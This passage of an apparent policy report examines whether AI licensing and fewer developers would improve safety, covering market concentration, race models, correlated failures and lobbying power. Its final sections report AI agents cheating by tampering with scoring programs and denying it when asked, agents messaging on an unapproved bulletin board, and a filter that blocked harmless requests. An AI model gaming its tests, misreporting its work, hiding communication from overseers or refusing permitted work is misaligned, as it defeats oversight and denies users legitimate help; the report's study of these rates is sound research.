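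Public computing programs address a separate problem, the cost of computing power for research. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot that gives researchers free access to computers, data and models, and it has supported several hundred projects. California's SB 53 called for a plan to create a public computing cluster, CalCompute. At the 2023 chip price used earlier, training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models would cost at least $30,000. At that minimum, the $130 million needed to reach 10²⁶ operations could pay for more than 4,000 such models.

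That money could greatly expand research on small models, especially at universities. But free computers would not help a group study a frontier model if the developer kept the weights private, or if the law barred the group from holding a copy.

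## Whether fewer developers would make AI safer

Guha and colleagues argue that licensing could harm safety as well as competition, because a few rich companies would control AI. Some AI risk researchers worry instead about a race among many developers. Licensing would add to existing concentration, so it matters how concentrated the market already is.

### How concentrated the market is

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that Anthropic received 55% of what businesses paid to use language models through programming interfaces in September 2026, followed by OpenAI with 31% and Google with 9%. These shares give an HHI of about 4,070, equivalent to a market of about two and a half equal companies. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A year earlier, the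 three companies had 40%, 27% and 21%, for an HHI of about 2,800.

Menlo's report is based on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Other measures produce a different ranking. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) tracks which companies are paid for AI by customers of the payments firm Ramp. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey about platforms for building AI agents. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers the use of six chatbots.

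| Measure in 2026 | Largest | Next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on model access, September | Anthropic 55% | OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Menlo Ventures |
| Share of businesses that pay each company, October | Anthropic 44.8% | OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | Kharazian |
| Main platform for AI agents, August | OpenAI 33% | Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | Marshall |
| Sessions on six chatbots, September | ChatGPT over 81% | Five others, under 19% together | EconoTimes |

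ChatGPT's share alone would put the HHI for chatbots above 6,500. Yet *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the web analytics company Similarweb described the market in July as splintering. Both could be right if ChatGPT's share is falling from an even higher level.

The market also looks more concentrated when measured by spending than by use. 岳 reports that open models account for 19% of the text that American businesses process with AI but only 4% of what they spend on models, because open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70. Use is the better measure for safety, since a cheap model can do as much damage as an expensive one.

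The number of frontier labs depends on how "frontier" is defined. Our World in Data reports that the seven models with the highest estimated training compute all come from OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Meta or Google. About half of the notable models in the underlying database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, which may be why Anthropic is missing. A reasonable count is five American companies, with several Chinese developers close behind.

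### Concentration without a license

Licensing can explain almost none of this concentration. The United States had no AI licensing law, and the federal review began only in June 2026. The review interrupted Anthropic's sales, yet Anthropic gained more market share over the year than any competitor.

Computing costs are a more obvious cause. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You. At that rate, it takes the company less than half an hour to spend $2 million, the amount assumed earlier for a license application. The largest training run in the database, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $1.2 billion at the 2023 chip price used earlier.

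In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek predicted that the market for the most capable models would tend toward natural monopoly, where one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. Training a model is expensive but serving one more customer is cheap, so the average cost falls as sales grow. A company can also reuse its staff and methods to make several models. Scarce talent, data and computing power make it even harder for new companies to enter. Vipra and Korinek expected much stronger competition among less capable models.

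Nobody appears to have worked out how much each cause contributes. The leaders' positions are also insecure. Google's share of business spending fell by more than half in a year. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, gained 2.2 percentage points in one month in Ramp's data, and average prices fell 21% in a month. A license requirement that kept out a new challenger like SpaceXAI would therefore harm competition more than its small cost to the current leaders suggests.

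### How a race can make AI more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the case for fewer developers. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

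A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *e* and *µ* are both 1 and no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. With two teams, each expects to win half the time. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, and a win is worth *s* to it. But it also adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

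With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time. A team gives up less by taking extra risk, because it will probably lose anyway. The balance moves to *s* = 1/5, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. For *n* teams, *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

### When more teams reduce the risk

The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team then expects to win without neglecting safety, so only weak teams take large risks. With more teams, a weak team is less likely to win. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two and five teams.

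| What each team knows | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*µ*) | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 0.5 | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Its own capability | 0.5 | 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 5 | 9.7% | 22% |

Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, so *µ* measures how large differences in capability are relative to what a team can gain by being reckless. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two when *µ* is above about 3.8, but only if capabilities stay private. If everyone knows them, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. AI companies publish benchmark scores, so the real race is probably closer to the public case, although companies know less about one another's unreleased models.

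The model supports licensing less than it first seems to, because it assumes that all teams have the same chance of winning before their capabilities are known. A university or small startup has almost no chance of overtaking OpenAI, so driving one out would barely change OpenAI's incentives. Going from five frontier labs to two might change them, but the fixed cost of a license is too small to force three of those labs out.

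A license could also reduce the risk without removing any developers. If officials could enforce a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster in the model would be no more than 10%, whether there were two teams or five. Enforcing that level requires a reliable way to measure safety, which regulators do not yet have. Without one, limiting the number of competitors looks more attractive, but regulators would have no good basis for choosing which ones to keep.

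The model also has only one prize. Today's labs release new AI systems every few months and share the market, so a lab that finishes second loses much less than it would in the model. The model's conclusions apply best if the labs believe one of them will soon gain a lasting advantage.

### Fewer companies to supervise

A regulator with 60 inspectors could assign 20 to each of three labs, but only one to each of 60 labs. Agreements are also easier among fewer labs, because three labs that want to check one another's promises have three relationships to manage, while ten labs have 45.

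Vipra and Korinek add that a company in a concentrated market may give more weight to the risks it creates. Suppose an accident frightened customers and cost the AI industry $100 billion in sales. A company with 55% of the market might lose $55 billion, and one with 1% might lose $1 billion, so the larger company has more reason to prevent the accident. Neither would bear most of the harm to people outside the industry.

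Economists have studied a similar question in banking, where a charter is a license that a reckless bank can lose. In 1990 Michael Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital and were less likely to default, apparently because their charters were worth protecting. But John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò pointed out in 2005 that banks with little competition charge higher interest, which can push borrowers toward riskier projects. A valuable AI license might similarly make its holder more careful, if the company believed officials would revoke it.

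### When many services rely on one model

Concentration also creates the danger that a single fault will affect everyone at once. Suppose ten hospitals use the same model, which has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. If each hospital used a different model with the same chance of a fault, and the faults were unrelated, the average number of affected hospitals would not change. The chance of a fault at one or more hospitals would rise from 1% to almost 10%, but the chance of all ten failing together would fall from 1% to close to zero. Most patients could then go to another hospital.

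Models from different developers share some faults. The attack that Zou and colleagues developed on small open models also worked on closed ones, and many developers train on similar data or on one another's outputs. Ten developers may therefore provide much less protection than they would if their models' faults were independent.

A shared algorithm can also lower the quality of decisions even when it works as intended. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that when companies compete to hire from the same applicants, each company can gain by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm, but the companies as a group can end up with worse employees.

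Suppose two companies each hire one of three applicants, two equally good and one bad. Each company ranks the applicants using either its own human reviewers, who make separate mistakes, or an algorithm that both companies share. The companies then choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

| | Human reviewer | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the bad applicant first | 20% | 10% |
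| Ranks the bad applicant second | 40% | 45% |
| Ranks the bad applicant last | 40% | 45% |
| Chance that someone hires the bad applicant, if both companies use this method | 52% | 55% |

If both companies use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, so they avoid the bad applicant only when the algorithm ranks that person last. If they use separate reviewers, the second company's reviewer may avoid the first reviewer's error. Yet neither company wants to go back to its reviewer alone, because its chance of a bad hire would rise from 27.5% to 28%. If both went back, each company's chance would fall to 26%.

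The loss disappears when the algorithm is accurate enough. If it ranked the bad applicant last in half of cases, the companies would do better by sharing it. The result also applies only where users compete for the same limited things, such as employees, so it has little bearing on a chatbot that explains homework. But businesses increasingly use general-purpose models for many kinds of decisions, including hiring.

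### Power over customers and officials

Competition gives a developer a reason to fix faults that its customers notice. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, the company can switch to another supplier, if there is one. Customers have much less reason to switch because a model might help a stranger make a weapon. They may even switch because of a safeguard. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable blocked harmless programming requests more often, and a rival without such a filter could win over the affected users. More competition could therefore make AI systems more reliable but weaken protection against misuse.

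Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that the few companies at the frontier have an incentive to underreport risks so that they can release models sooner. Most of these researchers work for Martian, a company that promotes sending each question to the most suitable of many models, and they offer no new evidence for this claim. The incentive they describe comes from companies racing to dominate a market, so it is as much a reason to fear the race as to fear concentration.

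A clearer drawback of concentration is the political power it gives large companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $105 billion a year by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Spending 0.1% of that on lobbying would come to $105 million a year. A few large companies can also organize more easily than many small ones, because each keeps more of the benefit from a favorable rule. Kapoor and Narayanan had this influence over policy in mind when they opposed licensing.

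Concentration could even weaken licensing itself, because a regulator's main penalty, suspending a license, is a credible threat only if customers can switch to another licensed company. When officials shut down Fable for 19 days, customers could use other companies' models. If nearly every bank and hospital depended on one developer, suspending its license would disrupt the whole economy, and the developer would know that officials were reluctant to do it.

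### Safety records of large and small developers

If small developers were consistently more careless than large ones, that would be a reason to have fewer of them. In December 2026, the company Gray Swan published results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's results with those in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

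| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the best models. But the worst came from Google, which is larger than either, and Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, a spread that developer size cannot explain. The open-weight models include some from the Chinese startups Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and from Nvidia, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Open-weight models are not a good proxy for small developers, since Nvidia is one of the world's most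 valuable companies.

Models rank differently on different tests. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was very bad at resisting it, and was also the easiest of 24 models to break in a public contest in November. The margins of error are also wide, and Opus 5.5's true cheating rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

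The leading labs' models have also done poorly in other tests. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it examined had cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. All five models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the results can't be used to compare large developers with small ones.

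A company's safety practices are also only loosely related to its size. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers on their safety work. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI a D. Meta also got a D, though it had far more money than Anthropic. The Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. The grades depended partly on what companies published, so a careful developer that disclosed little could score badly.

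None of these comparisons includes a university group or a startup with a dozen employees. Moonshot and Z.ai are small compared with Google, but they have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. The evidence therefore doesn't cover the developers that a licensing requirement would most easily drive out.

The harm from cheating also depends on how many tasks a model does. A model that cheats on 1% of 10 million daily tasks would cheat 100,000 times a day, while one that cheats on 40% of 10,000 would cheat 4,000 times. A more capable model can also do more damage each time. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident had been exchanging messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Few small developers could afford to run that many advanced agents at once.

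Even a perfect comparison of large and small developers would not show whether having fewer developers would make AI safer, because they all work in the same market. OpenAI's low cheating rate might reflect its wealth, or it might reflect pressure from Anthropic that would end if Anthropic left the market. To separate these effects, a researcher could follow individual labs over time. If labs spent fewer days testing a model when a close rival had just released one, that would support the race argument. If they fixed known faults sooner when customers could switch to a competitor, that would support the critics.
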